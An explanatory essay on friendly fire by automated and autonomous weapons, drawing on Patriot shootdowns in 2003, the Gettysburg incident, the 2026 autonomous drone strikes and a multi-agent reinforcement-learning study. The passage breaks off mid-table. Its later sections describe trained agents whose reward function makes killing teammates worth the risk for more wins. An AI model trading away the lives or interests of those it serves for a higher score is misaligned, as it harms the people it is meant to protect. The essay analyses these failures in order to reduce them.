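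Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison with people may not be quite fair. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to make it because they had no baseline for human accuracy. The team also argued that the software was valuable because it could search areas too large for people to cover, then pass what it found to a person to check.

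The US military's image recognition algorithms lost about as much accuracy in unfamiliar terrain as in bad weather. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or less in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one whose turret had blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores began to recover after the Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the software.

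Retraining can correct for distribution shift, but it takes time and pictures of the new conditions, and both are scarce at the start of a war. Retraining on pictures of Russian tanks also teaches the software more about Russian tanks, but wouldn't necessarily make it better at recognising Ukrainian ones.

### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

Later accounts describe progress but give few numbers. In 2023 the US military began collecting images of Chinese ships on a large scale, and in summer 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Putting such software on drones proved harder. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones meant for a Pacific war. The algorithms arrived late and had to fit many different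 aircraft and boats, and some drone makers preferred their own software. Sea spray on the lens of a small boat's only camera could also make the software lose track of a ship.

According to Manson, people in the US military expect to accept more errors at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area. They might use software that detects ships but can't identify them. Such software couldn't distinguish US ships from enemy ships, so commanders would have to protect US ships by other means.

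Automatic targeting has had mixed results on the Ukrainian front. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told a reporter in 2026 that it captured fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Matviyuk thought it worked well in large offensives against targets in the open. At the company, an operator still orders every final attack.

This is one manufacturer's estimate, and Manson's remarks come from interviews, so neither replaces a test with a known set of images. Vision software has improved quickly, and the best systems of late 2026 probably perform well above the Maven figures from 2024. A cheap drone can't necessarily run the best system, though, because the software has to fit on a small computer that the drone destroys when it hits its target.

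Some people with direct experience believe that recognisers will reduce friendly fire. Kraus quotes a senior Maven team member who witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 and insisted that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", because it would have detected patterns that the people missed. This is plausible for a single case, since software doesn't get tired or frightened, and in Somalia Maven once found a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen. But the same team member also said that a machine can't be worse than a human, which the 60 and 84 percent figures contradict. Software seems most likely to outperform a frightened gunner when the two sides' equipment looks different, the training set includes many examples of both, and the weather and terrain are familiar.

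Larry Lewis, whose research Brookings also describes, suggests that an uncrewed weapon can wait or move closer for a better look, because no crew would die if it were lost. This would remove some of the confusion caused by a distant or slanted view. But a drone with a nearly empty battery may not have time to look again.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a person in the loop. This account and those below draw on a single New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who had examined wreckage.

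The case for autonomy is fairly strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and that the group of about six that included this one sent out no radio signals. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer, costing a few hundred dollars, inside such drones. Its contents weren't encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code showing which kinds of object it could recognise and attack. Officials showed reporters two other drones with the same computer, but the newspaper's article didn't include the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

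The operators had apparently sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station and never reached a tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it struck a wall and scattered fragments over the area.

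The strike shows that image recognition software running on a cheap, widely sold computer can make the final choice of target in combat. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators had chosen a category of target, not a particular victim. The strike doesn't show that the software mistook people for propane tanks, because investigators described a failure in flight, and a drone with perfect image recognition could have hit the same wall. An error rate also can't be calculated from one crash.

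The Zaporizhzhia case is even weaker evidence about friendly fire. The city is held by Ukraine, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the software had to distinguish Russian units from Ukrainian ones. The physical danger would still apply to a drone used near friendly troops, because a weapon that recognises its target correctly but then hits a wall can kill anyone sheltering behind it.

### Why a good average doesn't protect friendly units

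A manufacturer might report that its image recognition software is 99 percent accurate. That figure is an average over every picture in the test, and friendly units may appear in very few of them. In a test with 10,000 pictures, 99 percent accuracy means 100 mistakes. If only 100 of the pictures show friendly vehicles, the software could get every one of those wrong and still be 99 percent accurate.

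The error rate on friendly units can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the share of test pictures that show friendly units, up to 100 percent.

| Share of test pictures showing friendly units | Friendly pictures in 10,000 | Highest friendly error rate that 99% accuracy allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 5% | 500 | 20% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |

Even the last row allows a rate 2,000 times the 0.001 percent needed in the air-defence example when friends outnumbered enemies 1,000 to 1. These are upper limits, and a recogniser with 99 percent accuracy might make no mistakes about friendly vehicles at all, so the error rate for friendly vehicles can't be worked out from average accuracy alone.

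The error that leads to friendly fire is labelling a friend as an enemy. Missing an enemy, or calling a friendly tank a friendly truck, also lowers average accuracy but wouldn't cause a weapon to fire on its own side, so a poor average doesn't show how dangerous a system is to friendly forces. Manson said that in the Philippines Maven's algorithms "couldn't recognize anything". A weapon that fired only on a positive match would have been nearly useless there, but fairly safe for its own side. The program in the Air Force test is more worrying because it was wrong with high confidence, although Simpson didn't say how many of its errors were false alarms and how many were missed missiles. The public Maven figures don't separate false alarms from missed targets either.

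Testers could publish the false alarm rate for friendly vehicles, which would be far more useful, but that rate is also an average. Suppose a test includes 950 pictures of friendly vehicles in standard condition, with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and 50 pictures of friendly vehicles with anti-drone cages, with an error rate of 20 percent. The overall rate is 1.1 percent, but a company that has fitted cages to all its vehicles faces an error rate of 20 percent. If its crews started welding the cages on last month, the test set may contain no pictures of caged vehicles, and the published rate would then be 0.1 percent.

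## Target descriptions that also fit friendly units

The port battery in the earlier example measured everything correctly but shot down its own side's helicopter because the helicopter also fitted its target description. A target description may be a set of features, an area or a signal. Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", which helps only when the instructions suit the situation. By Scharre's definition, an autonomous system fails whenever it acts against its operator's intentions, even if nothing in it is broken.

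Designers can try to narrow the description until no friendly unit matches it. Otherwise, commanders have to keep friendly units from matching it, for instance by keeping them silent or rerouting them. The second approach requires no change to the weapon, but the people at risk must know what it responds to, and their equipment has to work.

### Homing on a sound or a radar signal

The simplest target descriptions consist of a single signal. The German T5 torpedo, which entered service in 1943, steered towards loud propeller noise. The navy meant it for the warships that guarded Allied convoys, but it could also steer towards a German submarine, including the one that fired it. To reduce this risk, the designers made the torpedo run straight for about 400 metres before its homing system switched on, and crews had orders to dive to 60 metres and keep quiet after firing. Historians have attributed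 a few German submarine losses to the T5, but nobody survived to confirm this, and later research has attributed some of those losses to other causes.

A torpedo can also hit the submarine that fired it because of a malfunction. The American submarine Tang sank in October 1944 after the steering failed on one of its own torpedoes, which had no homing device, and the torpedo ran in a circle. A T5 could hit its own submarine while working properly.

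The American homing torpedo of 1943 avoided part of this danger because it was dropped from aircraft, which have no propellers in the water. A friendly submarine nearby would still have matched its target description.

Missiles that home on radar have the same weakness, since both sides use radar. Their target description is a type of radar transmission, and designers can narrow that description to certain frequencies or pulse patterns. In the 1991 case mentioned earlier, the missile lost track of an Iraqi radar and homed on an American one. Another American missile hit a B-52 bomber during the same war, apparently after homing on the radar that aimed the bomber's tail gun. The bomber landed safely. Its crew could have avoided matching the description by switching that radar off, but they would have lost the use of it for defense, which is much more than a submarine crew gives up by keeping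 quiet for a few minutes.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The missile killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like the Patriot's own. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, so a friendly aircraft was in danger from them only if it was mistaken for a missile.

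The Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry, the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The characteristics analysed included speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In all these respects, a jet coming in to land near a battery can resemble a missile diving at the battery's radar.

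The Tornado, the second of a pair, had just begun its descent and was at about 5,500 metres. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their display that meant an anti-radiation missile was heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met every criterion, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

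The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft, so the accounts probably measure different intervals. FlightGlobal adds that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The aircraft matched the description for only part of its descent, but the crew had learned to react quickly and engage early.

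The Tornado's crew didn't know that their IFF had failed, probably because of the power loss mentioned earlier. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

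All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an older unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have given the battery another chance to recognise the aircraft, but only if the fault had left Mode 1 working.

The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that picture would have made them more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked apart from its headquarters, not that the battery chose its targets without people.

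The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The planners who wrote that procedure hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the arcs their missiles covered. Another procedure existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

The board listed eight contributory factors. Sorting them by type of fault shows that better sensors alone would have done little to prevent the accident.

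| Kind of fault | What the board found | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The missile criteria covered weapons from all over the world | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
| Equipment | The Tornado's IFF had failed without the crew knowing; the battery lacked its communications set | A cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure; a working link before the battery goes on duty |
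| Training | The crew had practised on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Exercises with friendly aircraft that look like missiles |
| Procedure | The rules of engagement didn't stop the crew from firing at a misclassified aircraft; the battery had no Mode 1 codes; the return route ignored the batteries; instructions for flying without IFF were misleading | An IFF check after take-off; joint planning of routes and missile positions |

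The American inquiry emphasized the failed transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on that failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. This is compatible with the British findings, because a working transponder would have saved the aircraft and narrower criteria might well have saved it too.

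The description deserves at least as much of the blame, because in a large air campaign some transponders are bound to fail. The number of friendly flights that match a rule like the Patriot's is roughly:

matching flights = all friendly flights × share with no IFF reply × share that fly like a missile

Suppose, using invented rates, that one transponder in 100 was silent during the 41,000 coalition flights, and that one flight in 50 descended near a battery in a way that met the missile criteria. If the two were unrelated, about eight friendly flights would have met the criteria with a silent transponder. Criteria ten times narrower would have reduced that to about one, even with the same broken transponders. But narrower criteria could have missed a real missile of a type that nobody knew Iraq had. That would have put the battery's crew at serious risk, because an anti-radiation missile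 would have been aimed at their radar.

The Patriot classified targets using rules that people had written into its computer, without machine learning, and a person launched the missile.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock-on as preparation for firing a missile. The F-16 pilot fired first, with a radar-homing missile. According to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, the shot damaged the battery's radar, and Central Command reported no American casualties.

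The pilot's missile worked as designed, since its target description was a radar transmission and the Patriot was transmitting. The pilot also relied on a description, roughly "a ground radar that has locked on to my aircraft", which normally fits only an enemy. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew a missile battery's radar was pointing at the aircraft but may not have known that the battery was American. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing.

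The Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an enemy, and its radar lock led the pilot to make the same mistake about the battery. Two automatic weapons could do this to each other much faster than a pilot and a missile crew, if each treats being tracked as evidence of an enemy.

Patriots locked on to friendly aircraft on other occasions too. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes Lambeth, who has written about the air campaign, on crews who dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and radioed frantically to get a Patriot to break its lock. The rate calculated earlier, one mistake in about 20,000 flights, includes only the times Patriots fired on friendly aircraft. It leaves out these near misses, so it doesn't measure how often friendly aircraft came close to matching the target description.

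### The F/A-18 shot down in April

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to an aircraft carrier, when a Patriot battery identified one of them as an Iraqi missile and reported it to the command centre coordinating air defence. The centre then marked the jet's path as a missile track.

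Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile. Its crew decided the missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

As with the two linked tests described earlier, the agreement between the two batteries was weak confirmation, because both used the same type of radar and similar software to look at the same aircraft. The centre had also received the first battery's conclusion before the second battery reported. Checking whether any friendly jets were flying home along that path would have been much more useful than a report from another Patriot battery.

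The kind of fault that started the accident is less clear. Central Command's summary didn't explain how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. The jet may have met the criteria for a ballistic missile, as the Tornado met those for an anti-radiation missile. The equipment may also have produced a false track. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS account of Patriot operators in Iraq who saw false ballistic missiles on their displays and wondered whether they were real. In the television investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded system had contributed to White's death. If the system was generating false tracks, a narrower target description might not have helped, because the input data were wrong.

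The Defense Science Board was cautious about exact causes for the same reason, saying that investigators often had too little data to establish them. It was more definite about the conditions. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, friendly aircraft could have come into a Patriot's view millions of times, so even a very unlikely error would probably happen at least once.

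The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, eight with confirmed success and one with probable success, and none caused damage or deaths. The system would have scored excellently on a test that measured only how many enemy missiles it stopped.

The board recommended giving operators more control, and the US Army later changed its rules. Brookings reports that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. They may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The change may protect friendly aircraft less than it seems to, because in 2003 the Patriots classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A rule about aircraft wouldn't have applied to either. A person's approval wasn't enough at the time either. According to a 2019 study described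 by Brookings, the operator who fired at the F/A-18 had accepted the system's recommendation without checking it independently.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser's crew also mistook a returning jet for a missile over the Red Sea in December 2024, but the Navy's 152-page investigation gives little reason to think that a badly written target description was the main problem. A jet landing on a carrier has to fly towards it, as an attacking missile does, so direction does little to distinguish the two. IFF, position reports over Link 16 or a list of aircraft still in the air could have identified the jet, but none of these was reliable that night.

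Several other problems made these faults harder to notice. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information centre had changed while the jets were returning, which may explain why the sailors on duty were unaware of the IFF fault. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. TWZ reports that the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

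The planning had gone badly too. Air Force Times reports that the air-defence commander hadn't fully approved the carrier aircraft's defence briefing, and that not every unit received it. When the Houthis responded to an American attack sooner than expected, the Navy reassigned strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to express concern. The cruiser was responsible for the carrier group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident.

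Someone called out "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit, but the officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't shoot at it.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little challenge to decisions aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. This official summary doesn't mention IFF, but the investigation does, and a senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in the Aegis system. The summary therefore understates the role of technical faults.

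The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available on the ship, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Several pieces of that information indicated that the jets were friendly. The accident was therefore mostly a failure of equipment, training and procedure. It involved software faults and a human decision, and nothing in the published findings suggests that a learning system was involved.

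### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Three American F-15Es were lost to confirmed friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists them among 81 American aircraft reportedly lost or damaged in operations against Iran. The reason for the mistake is not public.

Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* also reports that the Kuwaiti fighter was alone and fired three missiles, which Central Command hasn't confirmed. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both aircraft carry IFF, which makes it hard to understand why the pilot didn't identify the F-15Es before firing.

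If those reports are right, a person in a cockpit made the decision, probably with a far better chance to look again than the Patriot crew had in 2003. The case would then concern human identification during a raid and would be little evidence about target descriptions in software, unless investigators find that the fighter's equipment had labelled the F-15Es as hostile.

Even less is known about the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet before the pilot ejected, and the investigation is continuing. Nobody has publicly linked either case to a learning system.

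### Attacking whatever is in an area

A target description can also be little more than a place. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, around November 2024, in which ten autonomous drones flew into a field and killed at least two combatants. They were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets, but he said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

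Unlike in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, image recognition helped select the targets here. It may have distinguished soldiers and vehicles from bushes. But if the drones really attacked everyone they found in the area, Ukrainian soldiers were safe only outside it, whether or not the software could tell them from Russians. The public account mentions no Ukrainian casualties, but it also doesn't explain how the unit made sure that no Ukrainians were in the area. One test that apparently went well is therefore weak evidence that the method is safe.

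For such an attack to be safe for its own side, no friendly soldier may be within the drones' reach at any time between launch and the moment the last drone explodes or shuts down. Checking the field just before launch is not enough, because people move. A commander could estimate the distance that friendly troops need to have from the edge of the zone as follows:

safe distance = e + r + v × t

Here e is how far a drone might stray outside the zone, r is the distance at which its explosion can still injure someone, v is the speed of the friendly unit, and t is the time from the last reliable report of the unit's position to the end of the attack. Suppose a drone might stray 200 metres and injure people 50 metres away. A patrol on foot moves at 1.5 metres a second, its position was last reported ten minutes before launch, and the drones hunt for ten minutes. The patrol's last reported position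 would have to be at least about two kilometres from the zone. For a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second, the distance is more than 12 kilometres, which would rule out most of a front line.

Commanders can shorten these distances by ordering everyone to stay put, so that v is close to zero. But the order has to reach every unit, including those from neighbouring brigades, and the radio jamming that makes autonomous drones attractive also makes orders harder to deliver. Lost troops, like the American scouts of 1991, could be in the zone without knowing it. Wounded soldiers left behind by their unit, or prisoners held by the enemy, might also be there.

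Small doubts about each unit also add up. If 20 friendly groups are nearby and the commander has a 98 percent chance of being right about each one's position, the chance of being wrong about at least one is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), assuming the errors are independent. A misplaced group might be outside the zone, but the commander couldn't be sure of that without knowing which group it was and roughly where it was.

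The drones also need an accurate fix on their own position. If false satellite signals shift a drone's navigation by a kilometre, it may carry out its instructions in the wrong field, where a friendly unit has no reason to expect an attack. A drone that compares the ground below with stored images is harder to mislead in this way, but fields and tree lines often look alike, and shelling changes them.

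Area descriptions therefore suit places that friendly forces have no reason to enter and can easily avoid, such as the waters around a CAPTOR mine. An airfield far behind enemy lines may also be suitable if no raiding party or downed pilot is nearby. A contested field close to the front is among the worst places to use an area description, because soldiers from either side may cross it within the hour.

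## When the training reward makes friendly fire worth the risk

In the last version of the hypothetical port battery example, the battery shot down a helicopter it had correctly labelled as a friend, because its reward function gave too little weight to friendly losses. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) tested the same trade-off in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated fighter aircraft, compared reward functions, and counted how often the aircraft shot down their own side.

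Four of the six researchers work at a Swiss institute for artificial intelligence and two at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. The researchers describe the work as a cheap and safe way to explore tactics, rather than as software for a weapon.

### An experiment without misidentification

The simulated aircraft fly at a constant height, so the battle is two-dimensional. In basic training, each team has two aircraft of different types. One is more agile and carries rockets as well as a cannon with a range of 2 kilometres. The other has no rockets, but its cannon reaches 4.5 kilometres. A cannon shot covers a narrow cone in front of the aircraft and destroys what is inside it with a probability of 70 or 85 percent, depending on the aircraft type. The shot can destroy aircraft from either side, so a friendly aircraft close to the target is also in danger.

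At every step, the software agent flying an aircraft receives the position, speed and bearing of the nearest enemy and the nearest friend. In a two-against-two battle, the nearest friend is its only friend. The simulator provides perfect information that doesn't depend on transponders that could fail or images that could be misread, so mistaken identity can't explain any of the friendly kills.

Some friendly fire could be accidental. A friendly aircraft may turn into the line of fire just as the agent shoots, or the agent may not have learned exactly where its shots will go. The reward function affects these accidents too, because it determines how strongly training discourages shots that pass near a friend.

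Training progressed through five levels, from stationary enemies to enemies flown by earlier versions of the agents. Selmonaj and colleagues compared reward functions at the third level, where the enemies followed a script and behaved most predictably. Each evaluation consisted of 1,000 battles. A battle was a draw if both sides still had an aircraft when time ran out.

### The price of a friend

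The agents learned fighting and fleeing separately. A third program, the commander, then learned to tell each aircraft whether to flee or which of the two nearest enemies to attack. The three reward functions assigned different values to the same events.

| Event | Fighting | Fleeing | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy | +1 to +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Being destroyed | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Destroying a friend | −2 | −2 | no separate penalty |
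| Leaving the area | −5 | −5 | −2 |

The reward for a kill was higher when the agent attacked from behind. It also depended on how much ammunition was left, to encourage efficient shooting, but the printed formula gives a larger reward when less is left, which may be a misprint.

The designers wanted failures to outweigh successes. In their example, an agent that destroys two enemies and then flies out of the area should finish with a negative total. It does, because two kills earn at most 4 points and leaving subtracts 5. The penalty for killing a friend is too small to have the same effect. An agent that destroys two enemies and its only teammate finishes with between 0 and 2 points, and in a two-against-two battle it has also won.

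The penalty for leaving the map was therefore two and a half times the penalty for killing a teammate. According to the paper, aircraft might leave the map only rarely, so each case needed a larger penalty to influence training. The same reasoning would support a larger penalty for friendly kills if they were rare.

The commander's reward function left out the penalty for friendly kills. The commander lost a point when one of its aircraft was destroyed, but the definition doesn't specify who must have fired. If friendly fire counted, killing a friend cancelled out one enemy kill, and if it didn't, killing a friend carried no penalty. Either way, the reward gave the commander no more incentive to avoid friendly fire than to avoid an ordinary loss, even though its orders could cause friendly fire, for instance by sending two aircraft at the same enemy from opposite sides.

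The researchers then compared 16 versions of the commander in larger battles by their wins, losses and draws. The best version won 63.7 percent of its battles and lost 16.2 percent. The comparison doesn't list friendly kills, so a version that won slightly more often by endangering its own aircraft would have looked like an improvement.

### Penalising the victim as well

The original reward function for fighting penalized an aircraft for being destroyed only if an enemy shot it down. Selmonaj and colleagues tried a variant in which the victim of friendly fire lost 2 points as well as the shooter. They expected this to make the agents more careful.

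The variant doubled the team's total penalty but left the shooter's own penalty unchanged, and the two types of aircraft learned through largely separate networks. The extra penalty therefore probably worked mainly by teaching each aircraft to stay out of its teammate's line of fire.

Friendly kills fell, but draws rose noticeably. The other events the researchers counted, including enemy kills, became slightly less frequent. The researchers interpreted this as more cautious behaviour, concluded that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance", and kept the original reward function.

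This is direct evidence that a reward function can lead agents to trade friendly lives for victories, and that designers may accept the trade when they can see it. The evidence comes from only one simple simulator and one stage of training. The agents also destroyed fewer enemies, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from less fighting. Results vary between training runs, so a small difference could partly be chance.

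The conclusion depends on how much worse a draw is than a win. If two pilots come home from a draw and only one from a victory, an air force might prefer the draw, especially on a patrol where destroying the enemy isn't essential. For aircraft defending a city from bombers, a draw could be much worse than a win.

Another variant gave each aircraft half of its teammate's reward in addition to its own. It performed worst of the three, even though each aircraft had a reason to protect its teammate, since a destroyed teammate earns nothing more. The aircraft with rockets scored better than before and its partner scored worse, perhaps because the partner could earn points from its teammate's kills without contributing much.

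### How much risk a penalty allows

A single shot is enough to show what a penalty of 2 points permits. Suppose the shot is certain to hit exactly one aircraft. It hits a friend with probability q and the enemy otherwise. If k is the reward for killing an enemy and L the penalty for killing a friend, the average score from firing is:

(1 − q) × k − q × L

Holding fire scores zero, so firing pays whenever:

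q < k / (k + L)

With the fighting agents' penalty of 2 points, the limit is one third when a kill is worth 1 point and one half when it is worth 2. An agent that maximised this score would take the shot even with a 30 percent chance of killing its teammate. It would accept the most risk to its teammate when attacking from the best position, where a kill earns the most points.

The formula can be turned around to find the penalty needed for a given limit.

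| Highest chance of hitting a friend at which firing breaks even | Penalty if a kill is worth 1 | Penalty if a kill is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,998 |

Only the ratio between penalty and reward matters here. Multiplying every number in the reward function by ten would make the penalty look severe without changing which shots are worth taking.

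Real shots can miss, or hit both aircraft. Firing then raises the expected score if the chance of hitting the friend, divided by the chance of hitting the enemy, is less than k / L, the reward divided by the penalty. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, a shot with a 40 percent chance of killing the enemy and a 15 percent chance of killing the friend adds 0.1 points on average.

The calculation also assumes that nothing happens if the agent holds fire. If V is the average score it can expect from waiting, the limit becomes:

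q < (k − V) / (k + L)

Suppose again that killing an enemy earns 1 point and killing a friend loses 2. If waiting gives a 60 percent chance of a clean shot at the same enemy, V is 0.6 and the limit falls from 33 to 13 percent. If waiting instead gives the enemy a 50 percent chance of destroying the agent, which also loses 2 points, V is −1 and the limit rises to 67 percent. The agent could therefore be fairly careful when it has time but reckless when it is in danger, which a test consisting only of calm engagements would miss.

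Losing a teammate can also do harm later, because the survivor may have to fight two enemies alone. The Swiss agents' training took later harm into account but gave each step 95 percent of the weight of the one before, so a loss 50 steps after the shot counted for about 8 percent of its full value.

The thresholds describe the behaviour that the reward function favours. The agents learn from the scores they receive in training, without calculating q, and may end up more or less careful than the formula predicts. The thresholds therefore can't be used to estimate how many friends the Swiss agents shot.

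Other rewards can also weaken a penalty, as Selmonaj and colleagues found when they trained agents to flee. They tried adding 0.1 points for each step an agent spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy. Over a 300-step battle this could add up to 30 points, while the penalty for being destroyed was 2 points. Agents trained this way survived for slightly less time than agents that received only penalties. The researchers attributed this to agents being able to collect enough small rewards to finish with a positive total even after being destroyed.

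An agent could earn back a 2-point penalty for killing a friend just as easily, by spending only 20 steps at a safe distance. A designer who adds a harmless-looking bonus for speed or position can therefore make friendly fire matter less to the agent without changing the penalty.

### Why very large penalties can make agents passive

A penalty of 99 or 999, the easy solution the table suggests, can make an agent stop shooting before it has a chance to improve, because its behaviour is almost random when training begins. Suppose that one in five of its early hits strikes a friend. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, those hits earn an average of 0.4 points each, so the agent keeps shooting. With a penalty of 99, they lose an average of 19 points each.

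Never firing scores zero, which is better than losing 19 points, so training reduces the agent's rate of fire before it has learned to aim. An agent that rarely shoots rarely gets a clean kill, and it may never learn that careful shooting scores above zero. If only one hit in a thousand struck a friend, the agent would earn about 0.9 points per hit even with the large penalty.

Rare, large penalties also make it hard to tell good behaviour from bad. At the 1 percent limit, 99 out of 100 hits earn 1 point each and the one that strikes a friend loses 99. A batch of 100 hits has a 37 percent chance of including no friend, and firing then appears to earn 1 point per hit, although its true average is zero. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 10,000 hits. With a penalty of 2 and the same risk to friends, it takes about nine hits.

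The extra draws in the Swiss experiment may be a mild form of this passivity, although the variant only doubled the team's penalty. Designers can reduce the problem by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent's aim improves. But by then the agent may have learned tactics that depend on shooting past friendly forces, and it would have to unlearn them.

### Capping the rate instead

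In constrained training, the designer sets the highest acceptable rate of friendly hits, for example one in every 100 battles, and the software looks for the highest-scoring agent that stays within that limit. The designer then doesn't have to guess the right penalty for a friendly hit.

A common way to do this is to let the penalty change during training. After each batch of battles, the software applies a rule such as:

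new penalty = old penalty + s × (measured rate − cap)

The penalty can't go below zero, and s controls how quickly it changes. Suppose s is 50 and the cap is one friendly hit per 100 battles. If the agent hits four friends in 100 battles, the penalty rises by 1.5 points. If the rate later drops to one hit in 200 battles, the penalty falls by 0.25 points, which gives the agent more reason to fight again.

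The difference is clearest with three invented agents, each tested in 1,000 battles.

| Agent | Wins | Friendly kills |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 700 | 60 |
| Careful | 620 | 8 |
| Passive | 100 | 0 |

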